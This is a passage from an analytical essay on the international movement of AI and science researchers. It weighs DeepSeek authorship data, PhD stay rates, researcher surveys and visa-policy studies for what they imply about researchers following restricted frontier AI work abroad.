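In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (April 2025), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the career histories of the 223 researchers who wrote the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Only 24% had American ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the United States.

Their June update (Hoover Institution, 2026) adds the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models, bringing the total to 356 authors. The update includes institutional histories for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

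The share would be 65% of the 356 authors if the other 85 had all worked only in China, and 41% if none had. The higher end seems more likely, because people missing from publication records tend to be young and to have had few chances to work abroad.

Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 80 authors with any American affiliation are now in China. The update concludes that the United States has a retention problem because its institutions "train researchers who leave".

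This result differs from the 87% stay rate largely because the sample comes from a Chinese lab. If such a lab had hired all ten of the people who went to China in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, the return rate among its staff with American experience would be 100%, although only 10% of the original group went to China. The 87 who stayed would not be counted because they work elsewhere. DeepSeek's figure is lower than 100%, presumably because some of its authors have since left China or contributed from abroad.

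Johnston and Zegart report that the length of a researcher's stay in the United States did not predict whether they returned to China. Thirteen authors in the sample had stayed five or more years, and most of them returned. But nearly everyone in the sample had some reason to be in China, and 13 people are too few to reveal anything but a very strong pattern. The finding therefore doesn't show that researchers are as likely to return after ten years as after one.

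Johnston and Zegart identify 31 people who appear on all seven of the DeepSeek papers they studied, and call them the Key Team. Ten of the 31 have only ever worked in China, so up to 21 have had an affiliation abroad. This is compatible with The Economist's finding that no core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 had a foreign degree, because a researcher can gain a foreign affiliation through a visiting year or an internship.

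Authors with American experience also seem to be more established. They average 4,108 citations, while the median for all authors is 681. A few very highly cited people can raise an average far above the median, so the real gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. DeepSeek's success has also raised its authors' citation counts. The median for all authors was 249 a year earlier.

The large group of researchers with no foreign experience adds to the evidence from R1 that a Chinese lab could continue frontier research even if nobody moved from the United States to follow the work.

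### Staff lists of American labs

A staff list from an American lab has the opposite bias, because it includes foreign researchers who stayed and leaves out those who went home. For example, Meta's first 11 superintelligence hires were all immigrants. *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) lists seven who came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and the hardware start-up Sesame. At least nine therefore came from other American companies and could change jobs without leaving the country.

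A leaked list of the wider team suggests a similar pattern. According to Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, half of the team came from China and 75% were first-generation immigrants. About 40% had worked at OpenAI, 20% at Google DeepMind and 15% at Scale AI, a start-up in which Meta had invested heavily. The list is unofficial, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the names Meta announced.

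Staff lists also show a weakness in using first degrees to identify researchers' origins. MacroPolo (2023) identified 32 Chinese contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 from either a Chinese first degree or local media reports. Of these, 11 had done their undergraduate studies in China and 21 in the United States, so the latter group would appear as American in the conference counts. Nearly 80% of the 32 had earned graduate degrees in the United States and stayed.

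The Economist found that 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had a Chinese degree, but its analysis probably has the same weakness, because it would miss a Chinese citizen who studied only in the United States. Degree records may therefore undercount the people at American labs who could easily move to China.

Most of the foreign researchers on these lists probably came to the United States years before a lab hired them. In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) studied the careers of 1,757 people with AI-related PhDs from top American programmes. More than half had done their undergraduate degrees abroad, and almost 30% had done so in low- and middle-income Asian countries, mainly India and China.

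Immigrant graduates were more likely than Americans to join leading AI companies, even after Fry and Glennon controlled for many other differences. They often got in through an internship. Students from the Asian group relied more than others on a supervisor with industry contacts to get an internship, and were more likely than chance would predict to have a supervisor from their home country. These are correlations, so they don't prove that supervisors caused the difference. If this account is right, a fall in the number of foreign students would take five years or more to show up fully in lab staff lists.

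### Falling arrivals in the AI Index

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States may already have fallen sharply. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts the decline at 89% since 2017 and 80% in the latest year. It adds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country.

The data come from Zeki, which also produced the earlier lab staff figures. For the AI Index, Zeki used a much broader group of 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models, as Stanford HAI explains in an appendix. Most of them would not count as elite researchers under any definition used for frontier labs or NeurIPS.

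The online version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) illustrates its headline about people moving to the United States with a chart of net flows. The American figure fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. A fall of that size could come from fewer arrivals, more departures or both, as these invented numbers show.

| | Arrivals | Departures | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
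| Peak | 425 | 100 | 325 |
| Fewer people arrive | 126 | 100 | 26 |
| More people leave | 425 | 399 | 26 |

The chapter doesn't publish arrivals and departures separately, so it isn't clear which of these happened.

The chart's units are also unclear, but they are probably people per month. The chart shows a 12-month rolling average, and every country's value for 2025 is a multiple of one-twelfth, as an average of 12 monthly headcounts would be. The American net gain was therefore probably 26 people a month, or about 312 over the year, compared with a rate of about 3,900 a year at the peak. If the headline percentages refer to this series, the net gain was about 236 people a month in 2017 and 130 in 2024. In that case, it was higher in 2022 than in 2017, so it did not decline steadily over the whole period.

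The United States still has the most AI researchers despite the collapse in its net inflow because annual migration is small compared with the number already there. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, so a net gain of 312 is only 0.14% of the total. India is next with 50,460. Even if the United States began to lose 3,900 people a year, as many as it was gaining at the peak, it would take more than 40 years to fall to India's current level. In practice, the total also grows when people already living in the country publish their first AI research. This ranking covers only the 21 countries in the dataset, which do not include China.

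The missing data on China may also affect the flows. The 2025 net flows of all 21 countries add up to +0.3, almost zero, as they would if Zeki recorded only moves among those countries, because each arrival in one would be a departure from another. If so, the series leaves out every move between the United States and China, such as a researcher leaving OpenAI for Tencent or a student arriving from Beijing.

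Part of the fall in 2025 may also disappear as Zeki updates its data. When people haven't updated their online profiles, Zeki assumes that they still live in their last known country. It therefore misses some recent moves in both directions, which pushes the net flow towards zero. Students who arrived in 2025 may not have produced any AI work yet, so Zeki would identify them only later.

India's large net outflow also shrank, to 16.9 a month in 2025. That could mean fewer Indian researchers are moving to the United States, but late updates would also make the outflow look smaller. A real decline in arrivals is still likely, and Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that fewer Chinese researchers are coming. A decline of 80% in one year is much less certain.

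### Stay rates of foreign PhD graduates

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation, follows a far larger group of foreign students who earned American doctorates in science and engineering, and estimates how many still live in the United States. The table gives the rates for February 2023 from *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026).

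| Group | About 5 years after the PhD | About 10 years after the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Citizens of China | 83% | 85% |
| Citizens of India | 86% | 75% |
| Citizens of Iran | 97% | 96% |
| Citizens of South Korea | 50% | 45% |
| Citizens of Canada | 59% | 62% |
| Citizens of European countries | 63% | 57% |

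The two columns describe different people. The five-year rates cover people who graduated from 2017 to 2019, and the ten-year rates cover people who graduated from 2012 to 2014. The higher ten-year rate for China therefore doesn't mean that people left and came back.

Both Chinese rates are well within the 79% to 92% interval for the AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed. Elite Chinese AI researchers seem about as likely to leave as other Chinese scientists with American doctorates.

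The rates also help explain how American labs can keep most of their Chinese researchers while Chinese labs still find many returnees. NCSES reports that about 2,700 of the 15,800 Chinese graduates from the 2017 to 2019 classes had left the United States by 2023. Not all of them went to China, and most did not work on AI, but even a low exit rate produces many departures from a group this large.

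The differences between nationalities suggest that opportunities at home affect whether graduates stay abroad. South Korea has large technology companies and strong universities, and half of South Korean graduates leave the country where they studied within about five years. Almost all Iranian graduates stay, perhaps because they have fewer good jobs to return to. A restriction might therefore affect two colleagues in the same lab differently, depending on the opportunities in their home countries.

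The rates for individual fields are less reliable than those for the largest countries. In the previous edition, NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024), the ten-year rate for computer and mathematical sciences was 63%, 13 points lower than in the table, and the five-year rate was 79%, 4 points higher. People who graduated only two years apart are unlikely to differ that much. NCSES has changed how it classifies fields, which may account for part of the difference.

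Neither NCSES nor Sheehan and Zhuang provides much evidence about recent doctoral graduates, who may be returning more often. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. If 12% of the 2019 group had already returned and 10% of the rest returned over the next six years, the total would be only about 21% (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10).

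Higher return rates among new graduates could explain the rest of the gap. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around them return to China. Returnees may also be more likely to publish at NeurIPS than staff at secretive American labs, which would make returning look more common than it is.

New graduates' plans show no sign of an exodus up to 2023. According to NCSES's *Intention to stay in the U.S. after doctorate receipt*, 76.2% of temporary visa holders who finished research doctorates in 2023 intended to stay, up from 74.3% in 2017. Such plans have been accurate for the group as a whole. Between 71% and 74% of those who graduated from 2017 to 2019 intended to stay, and 73% of the science and engineering graduates from roughly the same years were living in the United States in 2023. These graduates answered when they had to decide where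 to live anyway, and many probably already had a job lined up.

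## Surveys of where researchers say they would move

Career records rarely show why someone moved, and they never show who would like to leave but hasn't. Surveys can cover both. But saying you would move abroad is much easier than doing it, which requires finding a job, getting a visa and often persuading a family to come too. Most people in surveys of AI researchers could also stay where they are, unlike new doctoral graduates.

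### The 2019 survey of conference authors

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports the broadest survey of elite AI researchers. In September and October 2019, the team contacted 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) responded. Of the 452 respondents whose country the team could identify, 209 lived in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom and only 21 in China.

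Each respondent saw a list of countries, excluding the one where they lived, and picked any that they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving to" for work or study within three years. They could also type in another country or choose "none of these". Nearly 60% of those living outside the United States picked it. The United Kingdom came next with 35%, followed by Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%), France (16%) and China (10%).

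The results depend partly on which countries the survey listed. It left out Germany, although as many respondents lived there as in Canada or Switzerland. It also left out the United Arab Emirates, which ControlAI names as a place where American companies might move. Some people who would have ticked these countries probably did not think to type them in.

China appealed mainly to people who had studied there. About 53% of respondents with a Chinese first degree saw a better than one-in-four chance of moving to China, compared with around 5% of everyone else. At least half of every origin group picked the United States. If these preferences still held, few researchers from other countries would follow restricted work to China. More of them would consider Britain, Canada or Switzerland, whether or not a lab there could offer the same work. But the survey took place three years before ChatGPT's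 release, when China had much less frontier research.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked which factors mattered when people considered working or studying in another country. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Factor | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
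| Friends, family or other personal relations there | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives in the destination | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

These shares measure how many people care about a factor, but not how much weight they give it. A restriction would damage professional opportunities for people who train frontier models, but it would not change the lifestyle, friends or family that might keep them where they are.

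Good science alone may not attract researchers. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of *Nature*, mostly American and European academics. More than 60% expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

Immigration, the last factor in the table, looks unimportant partly because it doesn't apply to citizens. Among respondents in the United States who earned their first degree elsewhere, 40% said current immigration difficulties affected their thinking about a move, compared with 14% in Switzerland.

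Another question covered obstacles to high-quality AI research in the respondent's own country. In the United States, 69% called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom, 29% in Canada and 16% in China. The 69% probably includes people with no visa problem of their own, such as American citizens who couldn't hire a foreign student.

Respondents in the United States complained the most about visas but were the least inclined to leave. Of these respondents, 37% said there was no country they had more than a 25% chance of moving to. The share was 23% in Germany, 21% in France, and between 14% and 17% in China, Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom. High dissatisfaction with a government's rules is therefore poor evidence that researchers are about to leave.

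### Recent graduates of American AI programmes

A few months later, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed people who had recently earned AI doctorates at leading American universities. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports that 254 of 2,325 people replied (11%). Most respondents were American citizens, and 83% of all respondents worked in the United States.

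Of the non-citizens working in the United States, 60% had experienced significant difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12% of those working in other countries. Of those who had difficulties in the United States, 77% said this made them more likely to leave.

Only 69 non-citizens in the United States and 24 elsewhere answered the question about difficulties, so the 12% represents three people. About 32 people, or 46% of the non-citizens in the United States (0.60 × 0.77), said that immigration problems had made them more likely to leave. That answer doesn't show how likely they were to leave, because someone whose chance of leaving rose from 5% to 10% could truthfully give it, as could someone who had already decided to go. All of them were still working in the United States, and 74% of the temporary residents in the survey planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship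 there.

Aiken and colleagues also heard from 43 graduates who had left the United States. Asked for their main reasons in their own words, half cited family, such as being closer to relatives or following a partner's career. About 35% mentioned attractive research opportunities abroad, and 23% mentioned immigration.

Family was the most common reason among these leavers, but personal relations ranked fourth among the conference authors, most of whom were thinking about a hypothetical move. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it seems plausible that people think mostly about work when they imagine moving, and that family becomes more important when they have to decide. A survey might therefore overestimate how many researchers would follow their work abroad.

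### The people who don't answer

The surveys had response rates of 17% and 11%, so their results could be wrong if people who ignored the email think differently from those who replied. If 58% of respondents in the 2019 survey were open to moving to the United States but only 40% of non-respondents were, the true share would be about 43% (0.17 × 58 + 0.83 × 40).

Zwetsloot and colleagues looked up 446 non-respondents online to compare them with the respondents. The two groups were similar in most ways, but respondents were more likely to work in academia and had slightly weaker citation records. This check can't reveal differences in attitude. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* that people with a poor opinion of the United States or Britain might have ignored a survey from universities in those countries.

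The surveys' shortage of company researchers is a bigger problem for predicting the effects of a restriction. In the 2019 survey, 360 respondents worked only in academia and 109 only in industry. Academics made up 54% of respondents in the CSET survey, but earlier CSET research found that they made up only about 34% of graduates from leading programmes. Both surveys therefore include relatively few of the people who would lose their jobs under a ban on frontier training.

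People who have already moved are also hard to reach. Aiken and colleagues could not find working email addresses for many of the graduates on their original list. About 17% of those they couldn't reach worked in China, compared with 1% of those they could. Their finding that 86% of respondents were "not at all likely" ever to move to China therefore leaves out many of the people who had gone there. Of the 21 Chinese-born respondents, 71% saw some likelihood of returning.

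The 2019 conference survey has a similar gap. Fewer than 5% of its respondents with a known location lived in China, while MacroPolo found 11% of NeurIPS authors there in the same year. Now that China has more NeurIPS authors than any other country, a survey with 21 respondents there would provide little evidence of how the field as a whole would respond to a restriction.

### Polls since 2025

No comparable survey of AI researchers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, even though the Trump administration cancelled or froze billions of dollars in research grants and tightened visa rules in those years. The newer surveys mostly cover other scientists, especially those who depend on federal grants.

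The most widely quoted figure comes from a poll that *Nature* published in March 2025. According to Eos, a science news magazine, 75.3% of about 1,600 respondents were considering leaving the United States because of the disruption. The share was higher among postdoctoral researchers and PhD students, at 78% (803 of the 1,030 who replied), according to *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad—and they aren't looking back* (Scoles, 2026).

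Readers chose whether to answer *Nature*'s poll, so the respondents were not a random sample, and people who were thinking of leaving had more reason to take part. In an invented example, 10,000 American researchers see the poll and 2,000 of them are considering a move. If 60% of those 2,000 answer, but only 5% of the other 8,000 do, the poll receives 1,600 replies and 75% of them are "yes", although only 20% of the researchers who saw it are considering a move.

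The poll's wording also makes it unclear what share of American researchers were considering leaving, even among the people who replied. The question, as quoted by the Seattle television station KIRO 7, asked whether the reader was "a US researcher who is considering leaving the country". A reader in Germany would have to answer "no", just like an American scientist who was determined to stay.

In the same month, *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in American biomedical labs. Of those surveyed, 72% said they were likely to stay in the United States, and 93% said that six months earlier they had been likely to stay.

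This survey contacted a defined list of people, which makes it better evidence than the *Nature* poll. However, only 916 of more than 13,000 people replied, or about 7%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). The 93% figure also relies on memory, and people who were anxious in March may have remembered the previous autumn as happier than it was. Before the end of 2024, about a quarter of respondents had answered a question about their satisfaction with doing a PhD, and their later recollections matched those answers. This is reassuring, but it doesn't test how well they remembered their plans to stay in the country.

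A researcher can consider leaving and still be likely to stay, so the 78% of young researchers in one poll who were considering leaving do not contradict the 72% in the other who were likely to stay. For example, someone who reads foreign job advertisements every week is considering a move, even if they expect to remain. A poll that asks whether people are considering leaving will therefore suggest a larger exodus than one that asks what they expect to do.

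The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the share of biomedical researchers who were likely to stay fell by 15.8% among US citizens and 30.8% among noncitizens. Frontier lab staff don't depend on federal grants, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But in one way the 2025 cuts were closer to a restriction than the earlier visa problems, because they took away the means of doing the research. The drop among citizens suggests that some American researchers might also look abroad if they could no longer do their work at home.

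Prospective graduate students' interest in long stays in the United States was already falling before 2025. FWD.us, a group that campaigns for immigration reform, has surveyed people planning to take advanced degrees in science and technology abroad. Among those likely to study in the United States, the share who wanted to stay and work for at least four years fell from 42% in 2021 to 29% in 2024. The equivalent share fell by less for Australia and Britain and hardly changed for Canada. This decline could eventually reduce the number of foreign researchers at American labs, but it is weak evidence about the plans of people who already work there.

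### Comparing the answers with actual moves

A 25% chance of moving is much weaker than a plan to move. If 100 people each have exactly that chance, about 75 will stay. Many respondents to the 2019 survey probably didn't think in terms of probability and just ticked the countries that appealed to them.

Their answers may not be realistic, because together they imply an extraordinarily high rate of moving abroad for people with established jobs. The 434 people who gave both their location and their likely destinations ticked the listed countries 699 times. If each tick meant a chance of at least 25%, and nobody moved more than once, at least 40% of the group would have moved abroad within three years (699 × 0.25 ÷ 434).

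Respondents in the United States appear to have overstated their chances of leaving by a factor of at least two. While 37% expected no move, the other 63% each claimed a chance of more than 25%, which implies that at least 16% of the whole group would leave within three years (0.63 × 0.25). In the Carnegie Endowment study, 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers were still at American institutions after six years, equivalent to an exit rate of about 7% over three years. The comparison is rough because that study covered only one nationality and the pandemic disrupted travel for part of the period.

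Aiken and colleagues avoided some of this trouble by asking people to state their chance of moving as a percentage. Their averages imply that graduates working in the United States put their chance of leaving the country at about 20% within three years and 40% over their careers.

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison for these figures. It matches people who earned science and engineering PhDs in the United States from 1980 to 2019 with their later publications, and uses the addresses on those publications to find where they worked. Like the study by Aiken and colleagues, it includes both American citizens and foreigners.

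| Measure | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Considering leaving, March 2025 | *Nature* readers who chose to answer | 75% |
| Not likely to stay, March 2025 | Young biomedical researchers | 28% |
| Stated chance of leaving within 3 years | AI PhDs in the United States | 20% on average |
| Stated chance of leaving during career | AI PhDs in the United States | 40% on average |
| Left within 5 years of the PhD | Science and engineering PhDs who publish | about 10% |
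| Left within 15 years of the PhD | AI PhDs who publish | 20–30% |

The graduates probably overestimated their chance of leaving soon. They put it at 20% within three years, but only about 10% of science and engineering graduates left within five. Their long-term answers look more accurate, because a career lasts much longer than 15 years and more people would leave in the later decades. Perhaps graduates can judge fairly well whether they will ever live abroad, but expect to leave sooner than they do.

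Shvadron and colleagues counted only people with at least five publications, so their figures miss researchers who joined a secretive lab soon after graduating. Because most such labs are in the United States, the true exit rate for AI graduates may be lower than 20–30%, which would widen the gap between what researchers say they would do and what they do.

Surveys can still help detect change. If people always exaggerate by about the same amount, a sudden rise in the share who want to leave could signal a real rise in departures. Some behaviour did change in early 2025. American-based scientists submitted 32% more applications for jobs abroad in the first three months of that year than in the same period of 2024, according to *Scientific Talent in America*, published by the Association of American Universities. Applying for a job takes more effort than answering a poll, although one person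 can submit many applications.

Actual departures have also increased in at least one field. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) reports that physicists who earned American doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years. AIP, which collected the data, considers them consistent with the intentions in the biomedical survey. But AIP did not ask the physicists why they left, and physics graduates may respond differently from biomedical researchers.

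The evidence for other fields is harder to interpret. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, cites a survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, in which 13% said their labs had lost researchers to other countries. If a typical lab had ten people and each affected lab lost one, 1.3% of the people in these labs would have gone abroad. Fortune adds that nobody can measure the overall change nationwide.

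It may also be too early to compare the 2025 polls with the moves that followed, because moving abroad takes time. Scoles describes an American physicist, Kenneth Long, who moved to France in February 2026 through Choose CNRS, a recruitment programme that began in April 2025. Governments are trying to create more such openings, and Canada is spending more than $1 billion to recruit foreign scientists and bring Canadians home.

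Even researchers who strongly want to leave may not find a job abroad. One scientist quoted by Eos would go "in a heartbeat" but saw "precious few jobs for someone with specialized expertise". Frontier AI researchers could also find few suitable labs, so some who told a pollster they would follow the research might stay, or move abroad to do something else.

### Questions about a restriction

None of the published results from these surveys covers what researchers would do if a law restricted their research. Zwetsloot and colleagues asked researchers about visas and, separately, about military work they might refuse, but not whether they would emigrate to continue banned research. *Nature* asked about a period of funding cuts and political pressure in which most research remained legal, as did Azoulay and colleagues.

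A few surveys do ask about rules that have not yet taken effect. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) presents survey evidence that proposed American rules would deter many international students from coming and from staying to work. But a student who would avoid the United States because of its visa rules might be willing to accept a limit on training large models.

SciOPS, a survey programme at Arizona State University, asked 280 academics, including computer scientists, about changes since January 2025. It drew them at random from a standing panel, whereas *Nature*'s readers volunteered for its survey. More than a third of the SciOPS respondents had abandoned plans on at least one research topic because they feared for their work or careers, and almost half had reframed a topic, according to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*.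 Nearly two-thirds were considering other career options, and 47% had explored retirement.

Under political pressure, many academics kept their jobs but changed what they worked on. This supports the idea that staying and switching to permitted work would be a common response to a restriction. But switching would be harder for staff at a frontier lab than for a university biologist, who can usually study another question in the same lab.

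A better survey could separate the effect of a ban from everything else that makes a job attractive. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between imaginary options that differ in several ways. A survey about a ban could offer pairs of jobs and randomly vary the country, the pay, the computing power and whether the law allowed frontier training. If people chose the jobs with frontier training only when the pay was much higher or the lab was close to home, few would be likely to follow the research abroad for its own sake.

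The choices would still be hypothetical, so Zwetsloot and colleagues also propose checking whether stated intentions predict actual moves. The three-year period covered by their survey ended in October 2022. If they kept a record of who gave which answers, they could now look up where those people went.

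## What happened when visa rules changed

Many researchers say in surveys that visa problems make them want to leave the United States, but their answers can't show how many would go. Changes in immigration rules allow a better test, because economists can compare the people or companies a change affected with similar ones it did not. A change can deter newcomers, who then study or work elsewhere from the start, or drive out residents, who already have jobs and homes in the country. A restriction on frontier research would mostly affect residents at first, so evidence about residents is a better guide to its effects than evidence about newcomers.

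### Lotteries and sudden rule changes

When companies file more H-1B petitions than the annual limit allows, the US government can choose among them at random. Suppose two similar companies each ask for 100 visas, and by luck one gets 60 and the other 40. If the company with 40 then hires eight more people abroad than the other does, the estimated effect is 0.4 hires abroad for each extra refusal (8 ÷ 20). Two companies' hiring abroad could differ for many other reasons, but those differences tend to cancel out across hundreds of companies.

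Most rule changes involve no lottery. Economists then often use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in an unaffected group over the same period. In an invented example, the share of Chinese doctoral students who choose American universities falls from 30% to 28%, while the share among other students rises from 22% to 23.5%. The estimated effect is:

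(28 − 30) − (23.5 − 22) = −3.5 percentage points

This comparison is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule change. Economists can check whether the trends matched beforehand, but not whether they would have kept matching. They also can't separate the effect of a new rule from the effects of other events that affected the same group at the same time.

### H-1B limits and hiring abroad

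In the 2004 fiscal year, the annual limit on new H-1B visas for private companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) used this cut to study 2,263 American multinationals. Glennon measured each company's dependence on the visas as the number of H-1B applications it filed in 2001 divided by its number of American employees.

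After the cut, companies that depended heavily on the visa increased employment at their foreign offices by 27% more than companies that had filed no applications. Much of the growth was in Canada, India and China. The effect was larger among companies that spent heavily on research. It was clear only among companies that had filed at least 1.6 applications per 100 American employees.

The cut came soon after the dot-com crash, which may have hurt the dependent companies more than others. Glennon therefore also studied the visa lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008. When a company lost out on visas equal to 1% of its American workforce, its foreign employment grew by about 12 to 16% more over the following years. The lottery test has a weakness too. The records don't show which applications were subject to the limit, so Glennon had to infer this from the filing dates.

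Glennon first estimated that companies created 0.3 foreign jobs for every visa they failed to get. In a revised version, she raised the figure to 0.4 for the average multinational and 0.9 for the most globalised, which had many foreign offices.

These figures count jobs and don't track individual workers. A company that can't get a visa for an Indian engineer in Seattle may hire a Canadian in Vancouver, and the data don't show where the Indian engineer went. The study is therefore good evidence that companies move work to places where they can hire, but not that workers follow a job across borders. It also provides little evidence about workers who already held an H-1B, because the limit doesn't apply to people who are extending the visa or changing employers on it. But many of the people companies failed to hire were probably already living in the United States, because Glennon's interviews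 suggest that American companies typically use the H-1B to hire foreign students at American universities.

Glennon's results apply only loosely to elite AI researchers. Computer-related jobs made up 69% of H-1B petitions in 2017, but most of these were probably ordinary software jobs. Her data also end in 2014 and exclude start-ups and foreign companies. In *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, an interview with Osmonbekov (2026), Glennon explains that start-ups have fewer ways around a visa refusal. Start-ups that fail to get the H-1B workers they want are less likely to obtain patents, be acquired or go public.

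A visa limit also leaves the work legal, so a company can keep a project in California and put a few of its staff in Toronto. Under a restriction on frontier research, it would have to move the whole project. If companies responded as Glennon describes, those with large foreign offices would be the most likely to try moving projects, and they might staff them mainly with people who already lived abroad. The research could then move without many US-based researchers following it.

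### Chinese students and graduates after 2016

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) studies the general worsening of US-China relations instead of a single rule. It dates the decline from 2016, when Donald Trump's presidential campaign made hostility to China a major theme. The data come from ORCID, a website where academics post their CVs, and cover 129,223 people who began science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. A computer program identified ethnically Chinese people by their names, and everyone else was in the comparison group. A similar dataset covers the first jobs of 50,890 graduates of American universities.

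| Outcome for ethnically Chinese people | Change after 2016, in percentage points | Change relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a doctorate in the United States | −3.5 | −15% |
| The same, for graduates of top universities | −5.7 | −21% |
| Begins a doctorate in another English-speaking country | +2.2 | +13% |
| First job after an American degree is in the United States | −3.6 | −4% |
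| First job after an American degree is in another English-speaking country | +0.8 | +33% |

The first three rows are about newcomers. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 fewer Chinese students started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 than would otherwise have done so. They found no rise in the share who enrolled at Chinese universities. Most of the lost students seem to have gone to countries such as Britain, Canada and Australia instead.

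The share of graduates who took a first job in the United States fell by 4%, or 3.6 percentage points. Only about 15% of the whole sample took a first job in another country, so leaving became roughly a quarter more common. These graduates had lived in the United States for years, but moving is easier for them than for someone in mid-career because they had to choose a new job anyway.

For established researchers, Flynn and colleagues measured publications instead of moves. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published 8 to 11% less after 2016, relative to similar colleagues, and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The paper's summary calls this "exit", but the term doesn't refer to leaving the country. The measure would include a professor who stopped publishing after joining a secretive AI company and miss one who moved to Beijing and kept publishing.

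Formal rules probably did not cause most of these changes. The decline began in 2016, two years before the main American measures against Chinese students and scientists. Enrolment also fell among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China, and it fell more in Republican-leaning states than in Democratic ones. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students stayed away because they expected hostility. If foreign researchers saw a law restricting frontier research as a sign that they were unwelcome, a country might therefore lose some of them before the law took effect.

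The estimate for newcomers may be slightly too high. American doctoral programmes have limited places, and if other students took the ones Chinese students no longer wanted, the comparison group would have changed too. Ethnically Chinese students made up 16% of the sample, so if others filled every vacant place, the true fall would be about 2.9 points instead of 3.5 (3.5 ÷ (1 + 0.16 ÷ 0.84)).

AI researchers are only a small part of this sample, which covers 11 fields from agriculture to computing. People who keep an ORCID profile tend to have more publications and grants than those who don't, which makes them more like elite researchers. The fall was also larger among graduates of top universities. But the data end in 2019, before the boom in generative AI made American labs much more attractive places to work.

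### Departures around the China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but the programme often targeted university scientists who had failed to disclose links to Chinese institutions on grant applications. The department investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged two dozen, according to Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*. In January 2021, for example, it arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, but prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The government ended the programme, at least in name, in early 2022.

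To find departures, Xie and colleagues searched a large database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames whose first paper gave an American address and who later published only from China. In engineering and computer science, the number of such people rose from 77 in 2010 to 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021.

Departures were already increasing quickly before the 52% rise after 2018. Whether the initiative made any difference therefore depends on how the earlier trend would have continued, as the following estimates from the annual figures show.

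| Assumption, based on 2010 to 2018 | Expected moves, 2019 to 2021 | Actual moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves keep growing by 12.4% a year | 746 | 744 | −2 |
| Moves keep growing by about 15 people a year | 677 | 744 | +67 |

The initiative may therefore have caused a few dozen extra moves to China in this field over three years, or none. The pandemic could have hidden a larger effect, because travel to China was very difficult in 2020 and 2021. Xie and colleagues did not use a comparison group, such as Chinese scientists in Britain, which would have helped separate the initiative's effect from that of China's growing appeal.

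The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2023, has higher figures. According to a summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on the Chinese economy, departures increased by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The 75% includes moves to other countries, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures. In both versions, Xie and colleagues describe a steady increase in return migration, which makes it hard to attribute the whole rise to the initiative.

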